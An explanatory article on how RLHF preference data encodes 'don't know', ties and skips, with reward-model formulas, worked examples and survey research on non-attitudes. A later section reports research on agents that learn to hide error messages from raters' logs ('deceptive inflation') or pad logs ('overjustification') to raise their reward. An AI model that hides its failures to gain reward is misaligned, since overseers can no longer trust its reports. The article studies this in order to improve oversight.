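# Separating "I don't know" from "probably not" in human feedback for AI training

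## What a rater's non-answer can mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems using people's judgements of the systems' answers. It became widely known through ChatGPT, and developers still use it, alongside other methods, to turn a raw language model into a usable assistant. People called raters read an AI system's answers and say which of two is better, or whether a given answer is accurate, polite or harmful. Developers convert these responses into numbers and train on them.

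Raters sometimes lack the knowledge to judge a response. Suppose a chatbot has told someone that a certain painkiller is safe to take with blood-pressure tablets, and raters must answer "yes" or "no" to the question "Is this medical advice harmful?" One rater knows the drugs and thinks harm is unlikely, while another has no medical knowledge. Both may well tick "no", and the dataset will not show the difference. The first rater's answer is a reason to leave the advice alone, but the second rater's uncertainty, if it had been recorded, would have been a reason to ask a pharmacist.

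### From a rating to a number

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the method in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how highly people would rate an output. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher with the reward model. In this step, the reward model's scores replace the raters' judgments, so its mistakes in predicting those judgments can carry over into the finished system.

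*Preference Data*, the chapter on collecting ratings in Lambert's textbook, describes five-point scales that run from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle, and eight-point scales that have no middle and so don't allow ties. Raters judge single answers with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons or scores from 1 to 5. None of these formats lets a rater say "I don't know" except by leaving the form blank. In the early work that used eight-point scales, developers also discarded the strength of each preference, reducing every response to "A" or "B" before training the reward model.

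The standard formula for learning from such choices is the Bradley-Terry model. Write *a* for the score that the reward model gives to answer A, and *b* for the score of answer B. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

P(A over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives the higher-scored answer 88%, and adding 10 to both scores changes nothing. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the cross-entropy loss. For one comparison, the loss is −log P(chosen over rejected). It is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen answer 2 higher, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if it scores the rejected answer 2 higher.

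Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used a form of this loss with room for more than a plain choice. Their raters compared pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. Each comparison entered the loss with a weight *w*:

loss = −[w log P(A over B) + (1 − w) log P(B over A)]

The form had separate "tie" and "can't tell" buttons. A preference for A set *w* to 1, a preference for B set it to 0, and a tie set it to one half. The team left pairs marked "can't tell" out of the database. To allow for slips, the team also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, whether a pair was easy or hard.

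Questions about a single answer have a similar loss, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where *y* is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and *p* is the model's predicted probability of "yes". Lambert gives this loss for models that learn whether a solution is correct, and it works the same way for harm. When many raters label the same answer, the total loss is lowest when *p* equals the average of their labels.

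These formulas take a number between 0 and 1, so somebody has to choose a coding rule that turns each recorded response, including "don't know", into either a number or a gap in the data. The rule can be easy to miss, such as a default setting in a data-loading script.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe the assumptions behind the formulas: each rater holds a preference about the output, the task captures that preference, and combining responses recovers the true signal when raters disagree. They accept that this is reasonable when one answer is clearly better. It is less reliable for contested or unfamiliar questions, which people often answer without holding any opinion (survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes).

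### Six states behind one question

A rater considering the medical question may be in any of six states. Ties and incomparable options arise only when the rater compares two pieces of advice to judge which is less harmful.

| State | What the rater could truthfully report |
|---|---|
| Probably not harmful | "I know these drugs. Maybe one chance in ten." |
| About 50% | "It is safe with some tablets and risky with others, and this person could as easily be on either." |
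| No idea | "I know nothing about either drug." |
| Two answers equally good | "They give the same advice in different words." |
| Options that cannot be compared | "One is more accurate, the other is less likely to scare a patient off treatment. I can't rank them." |
| Refusal or skip | Nothing; the reason stays with the rater. |

A non-answer is any response that gives no judgement on the question asked, such as "don't know", "unsure" or a blank. It can still give information about the rater, as "no idea" does. "Probably not", "about 50%" and "equally good" are answers, because each gives information about the advice. Ignorance means having too little information to judge, and an ignorant rater may still tick "no". Skips are the hardest to interpret. A rater who could have answered may have chosen to abstain, but a skip can also come from any of the other five states, from distress at the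 content, or from a page that failed to load.

Economists are familiar with the overlap between "about 50%" and "no idea". Hudomiet and Willis (2012), in *Estimating Second Order Probability Beliefs from Subjective Survival Data*, studied it in the Health and Retirement Study, a US survey that asks older people for the percent chance that they will live to a given age. An answer of 50 can express a precise belief, like the chance of heads with a fair coin, or it can mean "I am very unsure". Across the probability questions in the survey's 1998 round, 5% of respondents refused to answer, while 15% of responses were at 50. A researcher who counted only the refusals as ignorance would miss any answers of 50 that meant "I am very unsure".

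It is even harder to tell a tie from a pair that a rater cannot rank. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person who holds several priorities at once, and they call these two states indifference and conflict. Their examples come from the trolley problem, a thought experiment about what to save from a runaway trolley. Someone choosing between an old sandwich and a plastic bag is indifferent, because no priority favours either. Choosing between one's mother and 1,000 other people creates conflict, because strong priorities favour opposite choices. If the form forces a choice, both cases enter the data as ordinary preferences. This loses useful information, because on Flanigan and Si's account indifference shows where a decision rule has some leeway and conflict shows where the decision is morally difficult.

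Philosophers use the small improvement test to distinguish equality from incomparability. When someone has no preference between two options, the tester makes one slightly better and asks again. If the options were equal, the person must now prefer the improved one, so a continued lack of preference shows that the options were not equal. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, applies the test to Sartre's student, who must either join the Free French or stay with his elderly mother. A slightly larger contribution to the war would not settle the matter for him. The same can happen when the stakes are low. Someone may be unable to rank a cheaper holiday in Lisbon against one in Barcelona with Gaudí's buildings, and a few euros off the Lisbon hotel may not help.

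Ordinary rating tasks do not ask the second question. Even if they did, the test could not distinguish incomparability from ignorance, because both can produce the same result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of bets on propositions whose probability a person cannot pin down, where slightly improving one bet may not make the person prefer it. A rater who has no idea which of two drugs is dangerous might likewise still have no preference between two answers after one gains a helpful sentence.

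Wang argues that choices alone cannot clearly distinguish incomparability from equality or uncertainty, and doubts that an extra button would fix this, because respondents would need careful conceptual training to use it reliably. Flanigan and Si are more hopeful. They cite kidney-allocation experiments in which participants frequently used an indecision option, and moral-dilemma experiments in which many people reported feeling conflicted. These experiments are decent evidence that people would use a general "I can't decide" option, but they don't settle Wang's doubt about whether people could reliably distinguish conflict from ignorance.

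### Probability and weight of evidence

A rater who reports a 10% chance of harm hasn't said how much they know. This missing quantity is usually called the weight of evidence. The idea goes back at least to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who argued in 1921 that new evidence may raise or lower the probability of a conclusion but always adds to its weight (*The Collected Writings of John Maynard Keynes*).

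The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point with two coins. One is fair, and you have watched it land heads in roughly half of a hundred tosses. The other has an unknown bias, and you have never seen it tossed. Half is a reasonable probability of heads for both, but you have no evidence about how the second coin lands.

A Beta distribution makes the difference measurable. It represents a belief about an unknown proportion (say, the share of answers like this one that would harm a patient) by spreading probability over the values from 0 to 1. Beta(y, n) roughly describes the belief of someone who has already seen *y* harmful cases and *n* harmless ones. Its mean is y / (y + n), and seeing one more harmful case, a "yes", changes it to Beta(y + 1, n).

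| Belief | Mean | After one more "yes" | After one more "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Beta(50, 50) | 0.500 | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| Beta(2, 18) | 0.100 | 0.143 | 0.095 |
| Beta(0.2, 1.8) | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.067 |

Beta(1, 1) and Beta(50, 50) are the two coins. The 10% rows matter more for rating forms because both of those raters would say "probably not", though one has the equivalent of twenty cases of evidence and the other has two. Seeing one harmful case would raise the better-informed rater's estimate from 10% to 14% and the other's from 10% to 40%. So a "probably not" can come from someone who knows almost nothing about the case, such as a rater who only assumes that most chatbot advice turns out fine. Adding a "don't know" button may not identify this rater, because they have an answer to give.

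Developers can usually pay for another rating or a specialist's opinion, and how much that is worth depends on the weight of evidence behind the rater's current probability. One more case would barely move the Beta(50, 50) rater's estimate, for example. The weight makes no difference to a developer who must decide now and cannot learn anything more. As Hudomiet and Willis point out, only the mean of the spread counts in standard expected-utility theory, so a 10% backed by two cases and a 10% backed by twenty lead to the same choice.

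Some philosophers would object that Beta(1, 1) is too definite to represent having no idea, since it commits the person to a probability of exactly one half. They prefer to represent a belief by a set of probabilities, which contains only 0.5 for the fair coin and everything from 0 to 1 for the unknown one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the width of that range is also an imperfect measure of the weight of evidence. Two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other can leave the range wide even when there is plenty of evidence. Both approaches need more than one number to describe a belief, but a standard reward model gives each answer a single score.

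### One hundred raters and four coding rules

Suppose 100 raters are asked, "Is this medical advice harmful?" Twenty say yes, 50 say no and 30 say they don't know. The share of answers counted as "harmful" depends on how the "don't know" answers are coded.

| What happens to "don't know" | Calculation | Share "harmful" | What the rule assumes about the 30, had they been able to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
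| Counts as "no" | 20 / 100 | 20% | None would have said "yes" |
| Dropped | 20 / 70 | 28.6% | They would have split as the other 70 did |
| Counts as half | 35 / 100 | 35% | Half would have said "yes" |
| Counts as "yes" | 50 / 100 | 50% | All would have said "yes" |

With the yes/no loss above, each rule would train a reward model towards a different prediction for the same advice and the same raters. A developer who withholds advice when the share of "harmful" exceeds 25% would publish this advice under the rule that counts "don't know" as "no", and withhold it under the other three. Without more information about the 30 "don't know" responses, the data support only a range from 20% to 50%.

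*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a similar exercise with ties instead of don't-knows, using real votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare the answers of two AI models. It recomputes the margins between models in three ways: dropping the ties, counting each tie as half a vote for each side, and counting every tie against one of the two models. Including the ties shrank the smallest margins, so dropping them made the votes look best able to separate two models. Ties were also most common between closely matched models, with a median tie rate of 21.1% among pairs with a margin of 0.1 or less. The rule for counting ties therefore has the most influence on the comparisons that are hardest to call.

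Many datasets go further and keep only the final label. Ghafouri and colleagues describe training reward models on the majority label as current practice. Suppose advice counts as harmful only if more than half of all raters say "yes". Twenty out of 100 is too few, so the label is "not harmful", and the 30 people who didn't know have the same effect as 30 "no" votes. Leaving them out wouldn't change this label, because 50 of the other 70 raters said "no". But leaving out the non-answers would change the label if 40 raters said "yes", 10 said "no" and 50 didn't know. Four in five of the people who could judge found the advice harmful, yet the rule labels it "not harmful" because 40 is less than half of 100.

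The wording of the question causes this, even if nobody decides that "I don't know" means "harmless". If the original 100 raters were instead asked "Is this advice safe?" and answered consistently, 50 would say yes, 20 would say no and 30 would say they don't know. Fifty is not more than half, so the same majority rule would label the advice "not safe".

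## Theory: what each way of coding a non-answer does to a reward model

Developers also need a coding rule when raters compare two answers. Suppose a chatbot writes answers A and B to the question about the painkiller, and raters who know the drugs prefer A 90% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a reward gap of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. Suppose also that 40% of the people rating the pair know nothing about either drug. How much of the gap the reward model learns depends on what the form lets those people do and what the developer does with their responses.

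### Coin flips, half-votes and dropped responses

A forced-choice form makes the uninformed raters pick an answer. If they flip coins, A wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74% of the comparisons, and the fitted gap falls to log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses the same mixture to describe paid raters who either judge properly or label at random. Raters who guess because they don't know therefore produce the same pattern of labels as raters who aren't trying.

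| What happens to the uninformed 40% | A's share | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| They must choose, and flip coins | 74% | 1.05 |
| "Don't know" counts as a tie, half a vote each | 74% | 1.05 |
| "Don't know" drops out of the data | 90% | 2.20 |
| "Don't know" counts against A | 54% | 0.16 |

The last row applies when a developer counts only outright wins for A.

When raters guess by coin flip, large reward gaps shrink by a greater proportion than small ones. If 40% of raters guess, A's share cannot exceed 80% even if every informed rater prefers it, so the fitted gap cannot exceed 1.39. An informed gap of 1 shrinks to 0.57. Liu, Cai and colleagues also describe a version in which careless rating multiplies every gap by the same fraction, which would be less of a problem because the gaps would keep their proportions.

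Ignorance also varies with the subject. Suppose every rater can judge tone, and raters prefer a friendly answer to a curt one 90% of the time, the same rate at which informed raters prefer the accurate drug advice. The reward model would learn a gap of 2.20 for tone and 1.05 for accuracy. If the two effects add up, a friendly answer with the drug error would score 1.15 higher than a curt answer without it, although the raters who could judge both gave tone and accuracy equal importance.

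A "don't know" button doesn't repair this if the developer records each press as a tie, which gives each response half a vote. The loss that Christiano and colleagues used is linear in the label *w*, so only the average label matters, and here the average is 0.54 × 1 + 0.06 × 0 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.74 again. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that under the cross-entropy loss, any two labelling schemes whose labels average to the population's preference give every reward model the same expected loss. Half-votes reduce noise but leave A's expected share at 74%. With 100 raters, the standard error of that share is 4.4 percentage points when unsure raters flip a coin and 3.0 with half-votes.

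The 74% figure is a fair estimate of how the whole rating public would choose, guesses included, but a poor one of which advice is better. Liu, Pan and colleagues assume that labels are right on average, and they motivate this with Francis Galton's 1907 account of a contest to guess the weight of an ox. The 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. Errors about an ox can cancel because some people guess high and others low. But when 90% of informed raters prefer one answer, coin flips by the other raters pull the average towards 50%, and hiring more raters of the same kind won't change that.

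Dropping the non-answers restores 90% only if the people who abstained would have split as the others did, which is the same untested assumption as in the yes/no example. If all of them would have chosen B, A's share is 54%, and if all would have chosen A, it is 94%. The gap could therefore be anywhere from 0.16 to 2.75. The lecture slides *Partial Identification* work through a similar case, the chance of a sale for houses that never went on the market, and point out that the range of possible probabilities is as wide as the share of missing cases.

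*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) compared the dropping rule and the half-vote rule with forced choices. Participants read descriptions of 15 pairs of patients and said who in each pair should receive a kidney. One group of 60 had to choose a patient, while a group of 62 could also answer that a coin flip should decide. The forced group gave the more popular patient 83% of its votes. In the other group, that share was 89% after dropping the coin-flip answers and 77% after splitting each one equally between the two patients. The team rejected both rules (p < 0.01).

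The two groups would match only if about 71% of the undecided answers had gone to the popular patient. This suggests that undecided people leaned the same way as everyone else, but less strongly. The result is limited evidence about ignorance, because these participants had all the facts the study offered about each patient. The totals also pool 15 answers per person, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent votes.

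### When the worse answer wins

Random guesses can shrink a preference for A but can't reverse it, because any mixture of 90% and 50% stays above 50%. A reversal requires guesses that lean towards B, which can happen because raters who can't check a drug interaction can still see that one answer is tidier or uses more technical terms. Suppose 70% of raters know nothing about the drugs and pick A only 30% of the time because B looks more polished, while the other 30% pick A 90% of the time. A then wins 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 48% of the comparisons. The fitted gap is −0.08, so the reward model scores B higher even though 90% of the raters who could judge preferred A.

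The share of informed raters who choose A is *p*, and the share of uninformed raters who do is *q*. If *p* is above one half and *q* is below it, the order reverses once the fraction of raters who are uninformed exceeds (p − 0.5) / (p − q).

| Informed raters who choose A | Uninformed fraction needed if they choose A 30% of the time | Uninformed fraction needed if they choose A 45.6% of the time |
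|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67% | 90% |
| 75% | 56% | 85% |
| 60% | 33% | 69% |

The 45.6% comes from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data of preference models. When one answer was full of jargon and the other had none, people chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time and the other 45.6% of the time. These figures average over everyone, so people who can't judge the content may favor jargon more strongly. Even so, the table suggests that reversals are mainly a danger where informed people are divided or where hardly any raters are informed.

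A lean also survives in large datasets. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that neural networks often tolerate a good deal of random label error, but ordinary training does not remove error in a consistent direction. In its example, a shift from 50% to 53% adds 0.12 to the gap. This is small for one pair, but across a whole class of prompts it gives the favoured style a steady advantage, and the final training step can then make that style more common.

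Here a "don't know" button would help even under the half-vote rule. If the uninformed 70% abstained, A would get 27% of the responses and B 3%. Splitting the rest evenly would put A at 62%, a gap of 0.49, which is far below 2.20 but has the right sign. The benefit depends on raters realising that they can't judge, and those who mistake polish for accuracy have no reason to press the button.

### Ties as a third outcome

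Half-votes force three kinds of response into a formula with two outcomes. The Rao-Kupper model, which dates from 1967, extends Bradley-Terry by giving ties a probability of their own, and Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, apply it to reward models. With scores *a* and *b*, and a constant θ of at least 1, the probabilities are

P(A over B) = e^a / (e^a + θe^b)

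P(B over A) = e^b / (e^b + θe^a)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) × P(A over B) × P(B over A)

At θ = 1 there are no ties, and the formulas reduce to Bradley-Terry. At θ = 2, raters call a tie 33% of the time when the scores are equal, 27% when they differ by 1, 13% when they differ by 2.20, and 3% when they differ by 4.

Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, derives models of this family from a simple picture of the rater. The rater forms an impression of each answer's quality, with some random error, and compares the difference with two cut-off points. A difference above log θ produces a vote for A, one below −log θ a vote for B, and anything in between a tie. A tie can therefore only mean that the difference seemed small. This assumption predates the model and appears in *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments* (1959), which begins with judges who are often "unable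 to express a real preference". That phrase could describe several states of mind, but the paper then assumes that a tie occurs whenever the difference falls below a threshold.

Training on a tie therefore pushes the two scores together. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes this effect for a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. For tied pairs, the objective is to make the absolute reward margin as small as possible. A developer wants this when two answers give the same advice in different words.

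Tie-aware training goes wrong when the "ties" are really don't-knows, even if it helps on data with genuine ties. In the drug example, 54% are for A, 6% are for B and 40% are recorded as ties. If the rest of the dataset has fixed θ at 2, the best-fitting gap is 1.03, slightly worse than with half-votes. If θ can adjust to this pair alone, the gap is 1.46, still well short of 2.20.

Liu, Ge and Zhu consider raters who follow the Rao-Kupper model but must pick a winner, so they flip a coin whenever they would have called a tie. They prove that fitting Bradley-Terry to these choices shrinks every reward gap, but never by more than log((1 + θ²) / 2θ). At θ = 2 this limit is 0.22, and a true gap of 2.20 comes out as 2.02. The loss stays small because raters seldom see a tie between answers that differ greatly. The shrinkage from ignorance has no such limit, because a rater who knows nothing about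 drugs is no better at spotting a lethal error than a trivial one.

Closeness is also only one of several explanations for indecision. McElfresh and colleagues describe five models, including models in which people decline to choose when both options are bad, when both are good, or when neither is better on every feature. The same recorded response would change the scores differently under each model, and none of the five represents a lack of information.

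### Modelling whether the rater answers

A two-part model keeps non-answers off the quality scale. One part describes whether a rater answers, and the other describes what the rater prefers. Let *p* be the probability that a rater, if able to judge, would prefer A. Let *m* be the non-answer rate among raters who would prefer A, and *n* the rate among those who would prefer B. Then

P(recorded vote for A) = p(1 − m)

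P(recorded vote for B) = (1 − p)(1 − n)

P(non-answer) = pm + (1 − p)n

A developer who drops the non-answers and fits Bradley-Terry gets a gap of

log(p / (1 − p)) + log((1 − m) / (1 − n))

The left-hand term is the true gap and the right-hand term is the error, which disappears when both groups answer at the same rate. In the drug example, if *m* = *n* = 40%, A's true share is 90%. But a true share of 80% produces the same data if 32.5% of A's supporters and 70% of B's supporters abstain. The true gap is then 1.39, and dropping the non-answers overstates it by 0.81.

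Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst can leave out the non-response part. Little, Rubin and Zangeneh (2017), in *Conditions for ignoring the missing-data mechanism in likelihood inferences for parameter subsets*, restate his two conditions for methods that fit a model by making the data as probable as possible, as reward-model training does. First, the data must be "missing at random", meaning that whether an answer is missing does not depend on what it would have been, once the analyst accounts for everything observed. Second, the parameters that govern preferences must be separate from those that govern non-response. If both conditions hold, non-response is ignorable. If missingness still depends on the unseen answer, the non-response is informative, and dropping it can bias the gap.

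Missing answers are ignorable when a page randomly fails to load. Skips by raters without medical training are also ignorable if the dataset records who has training, the analysis uses that information, and skipping is otherwise unrelated to preference. But suppose response A repeats familiar advice and response B corrects it for an unusual drug combination. Raters who remember the familiar advice confidently choose A, while those who notice the combination aren't sure and skip. These skips are not ignorable, because the raters who skip are the ones most likely to have favoured B.

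When only the separateness condition fails, non-answers can be useful. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026), in *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention*, study labellers whose chance of abstaining depends on the same parameters as the classifier being trained. If labellers abstain mostly on borderline cases, a cluster of abstentions helps locate the border, so dropping them wastes information. The benefit vanishes if the labellers' general response habits explain the abstentions equally well. The Rao-Kupper model is an extreme case of shared parameters, because the probability of a tie depends only on the quality gap and a single constant.

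Dittrich and Hatzinger (2011), in *Paired Comparison Preference Models*, fitted a two-part Bradley-Terry model to a survey of 98 students in Vienna. The students compared four hostile claims about the consequences of migration, such as higher crime or a burden on welfare, and 85 of the 588 responses were missing. Letting non-response depend on the answer a student would have given reduced the deviance, a measure of misfit, from 1018.5 to 978.7 with four extra parameters. An improvement this large would be very unlikely if the answers were missing at random (p ≈ 0.00000005). Allowing for this dependence also changed the estimated standing of the four claims. However, Dittrich, Francis and colleagues (2012), in *Missing observations in paired comparison data*, found little evidence of such dependence when people compared five qualities of teachers.

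In the Vienna analysis, Dittrich and Hatzinger treated "refuse to say" as missing but coded the 124 "can not say" responses as undecided, the same category as a tie. Some of those students may have found two claims equally likely, and others may have had no idea. After this coding, even a model designed for missing answers could not separate the two groups.

Another weakness of two-part models is that they can't be fully estimated without an extra assumption. The three equations above contain three unknowns, but only two of the equations are independent, because the observed shares must add up to 100%. Dittrich and Hatzinger could not estimate a separate dependence for each comparison either. They assumed that each comparison's dependence was the sum of two effects, one for each claim in the pair, and their evidence of informative non-response relies on that assumption.

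### Raters who see only part of the work

Raters' ignorance can affect the data even when none of them wants to abstain. AI agents carry out long tasks in which raters see only a summary, a log or the final result. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse what happens when such raters fill the gaps with their expectations. In their main example, an agent installs software and the rater reads a log of its commands. The agent can add an instruction that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention a package, the agent may have skipped it, or may have tried to install it, failed and hidden the error.

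The rater in this model has a belief about each possibility and judges the log by its expected value:

value of a log = sum over possible events of (belief that the event happened × true value of the event)

Suppose a skipped installation is worth 0 and a failed one −5. A rater who thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure values the silent log at −0.5, compared with −5 for a log with a visible error. Standard training treats that rating as the value of what happened, so the agent learns that hiding errors raises its reward. If the rater instead puts the chance of a hidden failure at 90%, the silent log is rated −4.5, and hiding the error gains only 0.5 instead of 4.5.

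Lang and colleagues prove that when such training settles on behaviour that looks best to the rater but isn't actually best, it produces at least one of two faults. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log. The first fault is *deceptive inflation*, in which the agent looks better by increasing the rater's overestimates. The second is *overjustification*, in which the agent does its task less well in order to stop the rater from underestimating it. For example, an agent might fill the log with detail nobody wants because the rater would otherwise assume that it had skipped a step. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done and leaves no time to plan the next week's.

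A rater who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent tends to behave would get the values right on average, but Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. Training also changes the agent's behaviour, so expectations that were accurate at the start may become inaccurate.

Later work brings the idea closer to how people rate. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) argue that people think in terms of features such as "the hand grasped the ball", rather than holding probabilities over every possible sequence of events. They recall an early robotics experiment in which raters watching a video sometimes praised a simulated hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew about this mistaken belief could credit the praise to grasping instead of to the movement on screen. *Mitigating Agentic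 Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) adds that access to the full record would not be enough, because evaluators may lack the time and capacity to assess all of it.

Raters in the Lang model always choose. If they also had a "can't tell" button, the developer would need a rule for coding it, and neither counting each press as a tie nor dropping the comparison would teach the agent to show its errors. If raters pressed the button for every silent log, counting ties would give silent logs the same score as visible successes. Dropping the comparisons would leave silent logs without labels, so their scores would depend on how the reward model generalised from other cases.

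### Could a better noise model absorb all this?

Some would argue that a new response option is unnecessary, because a rich enough model of raters' many kinds of mistake might recover the informed preference from forced choices alone. This is correct for random guessing at a known rate. In the drug example, subtracting the 20 points that came from coin flips from the 74%, then dividing by the informed 60%, gives 90%. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for 10% random answers is a correction of this type.

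But the guessing rate is hard to find. An observed share of 74% could come from an informed share of 74% with nobody guessing, 90% with 40% guessing, or 100% with 52% guessing. Applying a standard 10% allowance would give 77% and a gap of 1.19, barely better than no correction. Liu, Cai and colleagues propose checking raters with "golden questions", whose answers are highly certain, which should expose people who label at random. But a conscientious rater who knows nothing about blood-pressure tablets could still pass them all.

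If the guesses favor one response, the developer must also know which one and by how much. In the reversed example, A won 48% of comparisons with 70% of raters uninformed. A developer who knew the 70% but assumed the guesses were evenly split would calculate (0.48 − 0.35) / 0.3 = 43%, which is further from the true 90% than the raw 48%.

Lang and colleagues test the reply under very generous assumptions, in which the developer knows exactly what raters believe after every observation and has unlimited comparisons. They prove that even then, the developer cannot use the feedback to distinguish between two sets of values if both give every observation the same expected value, apart from a constant added to all of them. For instance, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely and their average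 value is 5, the feedback fits a value of 5 for each, but it also fits 0 for the success without suppressed errors and 10 for the success with them. An agent that learned the second pair of values would suppress errors. No noise model can help the developer choose between the pairs, because both predict the same answer to every comparison.

In other cases the feedback does determine the values, and Lang and colleagues show that small mistakes about the rater's beliefs then cause only small mistakes in the values. In their four simulated tests, standard training failed every time, while training that took the rater's beliefs into account found the best behaviour in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the feedback there would leave the values ambiguous. The results are good evidence that belief models can help, but the tests used the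 simulated rater's exact beliefs, which aren't available for real raters.

Lang and Forré try to loosen that requirement. In their theory, a developer can use an approximate belief model if it is flexible enough to represent all the values and feedback that the true one allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models, but there are no experimental results yet.

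Recording indecision may take less effort than modelling it. Flanigan and Si simulated people who settled forced choices at random, with a bias, or by always following their top priority. These choices reduced the learning method's accuracy a lot on some measures and a little on others. The method needed considerably fewer questions when the simulated people could report indecision, even if a single option covered both conflict and indifference. The simulated people knew their own priorities, so the result applies to ignorance only by analogy.

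Counting "don't know" responses lets the developer estimate how many raters could not judge, though the count misses those who guessed. It also doesn't show which answer those raters would have preferred. To find that out, the developer could ask specialists to judge a random sample of the skipped comparisons and check whether their preferences split the same way as in the answered ones. Lang and colleagues mention a similar remedy for agents, which is to supplement many cheap evaluations of part of the record with a few expensive evaluations of the full record.

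## Survey experiments on offering a "don't know" option

Since the 1960s, survey researchers have studied people who guess instead of saying "don't know", mostly with questions about public policy. They still disagree about whether offering a "don't know" option makes the remaining answers better.

### Answers that change at random

In 1956, 1958 and 1960, interviewers asked the same group of Americans the same policy questions. The political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers and found that many people had changed sides. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of the research that followed, reports correlations of only 0.3 to 0.5 between answers two years apart, where 1 would mean perfect consistency.

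Genuine changes of mind are an unlikely explanation. The overall split on each question hardly moved, so changes in one direction would have had to offset changes in the other almost exactly. Answers four years apart were also typically as consistent as answers two years apart, even though people had twice as long to change their minds.

Converse proposed a "black-and-white" model, in which some respondents hold a fixed opinion and always report it, while the others have no opinion and pick an answer at random each time. He called these random answers non-attitudes. According to Smith, researchers put the random group as high as 80%. With two possible answers, 40% of respondents would then switch sides between the first two interviews. The other 60% would repeat their answer, 20% because they held a real opinion and 40% by chance. The model predicts a correlation between the second and third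 interviews of zero for people who had switched and one third for people who hadn't. Predictions of this kind were almost perfect for a question on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, and fairly close for the other questions.

Likewise, a developer who asks AI raters a yes/no question twice and keeps only those who repeat their answer will still keep half of those who guess at random.

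In 1956 the interviewers also told people that they didn't expect everyone to have a view on every issue, and Converse separately counted those who said they had none. If Converse was right, many people still guessed when they could have said they had no opinion.

Two other researchers, Christopher Achen and Robert Erikson, each re-analysed the same interviews and concluded that the inconsistency came mainly from how poorly the questions measured people's views. The question about electric power and housing, for example, covers two industries. Someone with settled but different views on each might agree one year and disagree the next, depending on which came to mind. Smith doubts that people simply either have an opinion or don't, and suggests a continuum from no attitude through weak and changeable attitudes to firm ones. Clearer questions and repeated ratings can recover a rater's stable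 view if a vague question measured it badly, but they can't help if the rater has no view.

### Opinions about invented laws

Questions about a law that doesn't exist avoid this dispute, because nobody can hold a prior opinion about it. In a survey published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked about repealing the "1975 Public Affairs Act", a law they had made up. Smith reports that 33% of their Cincinnati-area sample took a side. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample about two real but extremely obscure laws, the Agricultural Trade Act and the Monetary Control Act, and 26% to 31% gave an opinion.

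Explicitly offering a "don't know" option removed most of these answers. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, report that the share with an opinion fell from about a third to around one in ten in both teams' studies when interviewers offered a "no opinion" option first. HuffPost's *Beware* (2013) describes one of Bishop's experiments, in which the share fell from 24% to 4% when people could say that they hadn't thought much about the issue. Schuman and Presser also tested the option on ordinary survey questions, where, according to Smith, it typically raised "don't know" responses by 20 to 25 percentage points. In a similar experiment in the 1978 General Social Survey, a large US survey, the share who couldn't place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative rose from 4.7% to 22.4%.

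*Opinions on Fictitious Issues* (Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick, 1986) tested three invented issues and concluded that people answered largely because of pressure from the way interviewers asked the questions and handled "don't know" responses. Later replications found fewer invented opinions, but they also used different answer options.

| Law and sample | Ways to avoid taking a side | Share who took a side |
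|---|---|---|
| Public Affairs Act, Cincinnati area, 1980 | None offered | 33% |
| Public Affairs Act, US online panel, 2013 | "Unsure" | 15% |
| Monetary Control Bill, Britain, 2006 | "Neither support nor oppose" | 15% |
| Agricultural Trade Bill, Britain, 2006 | "Neither support nor oppose" | 11% |

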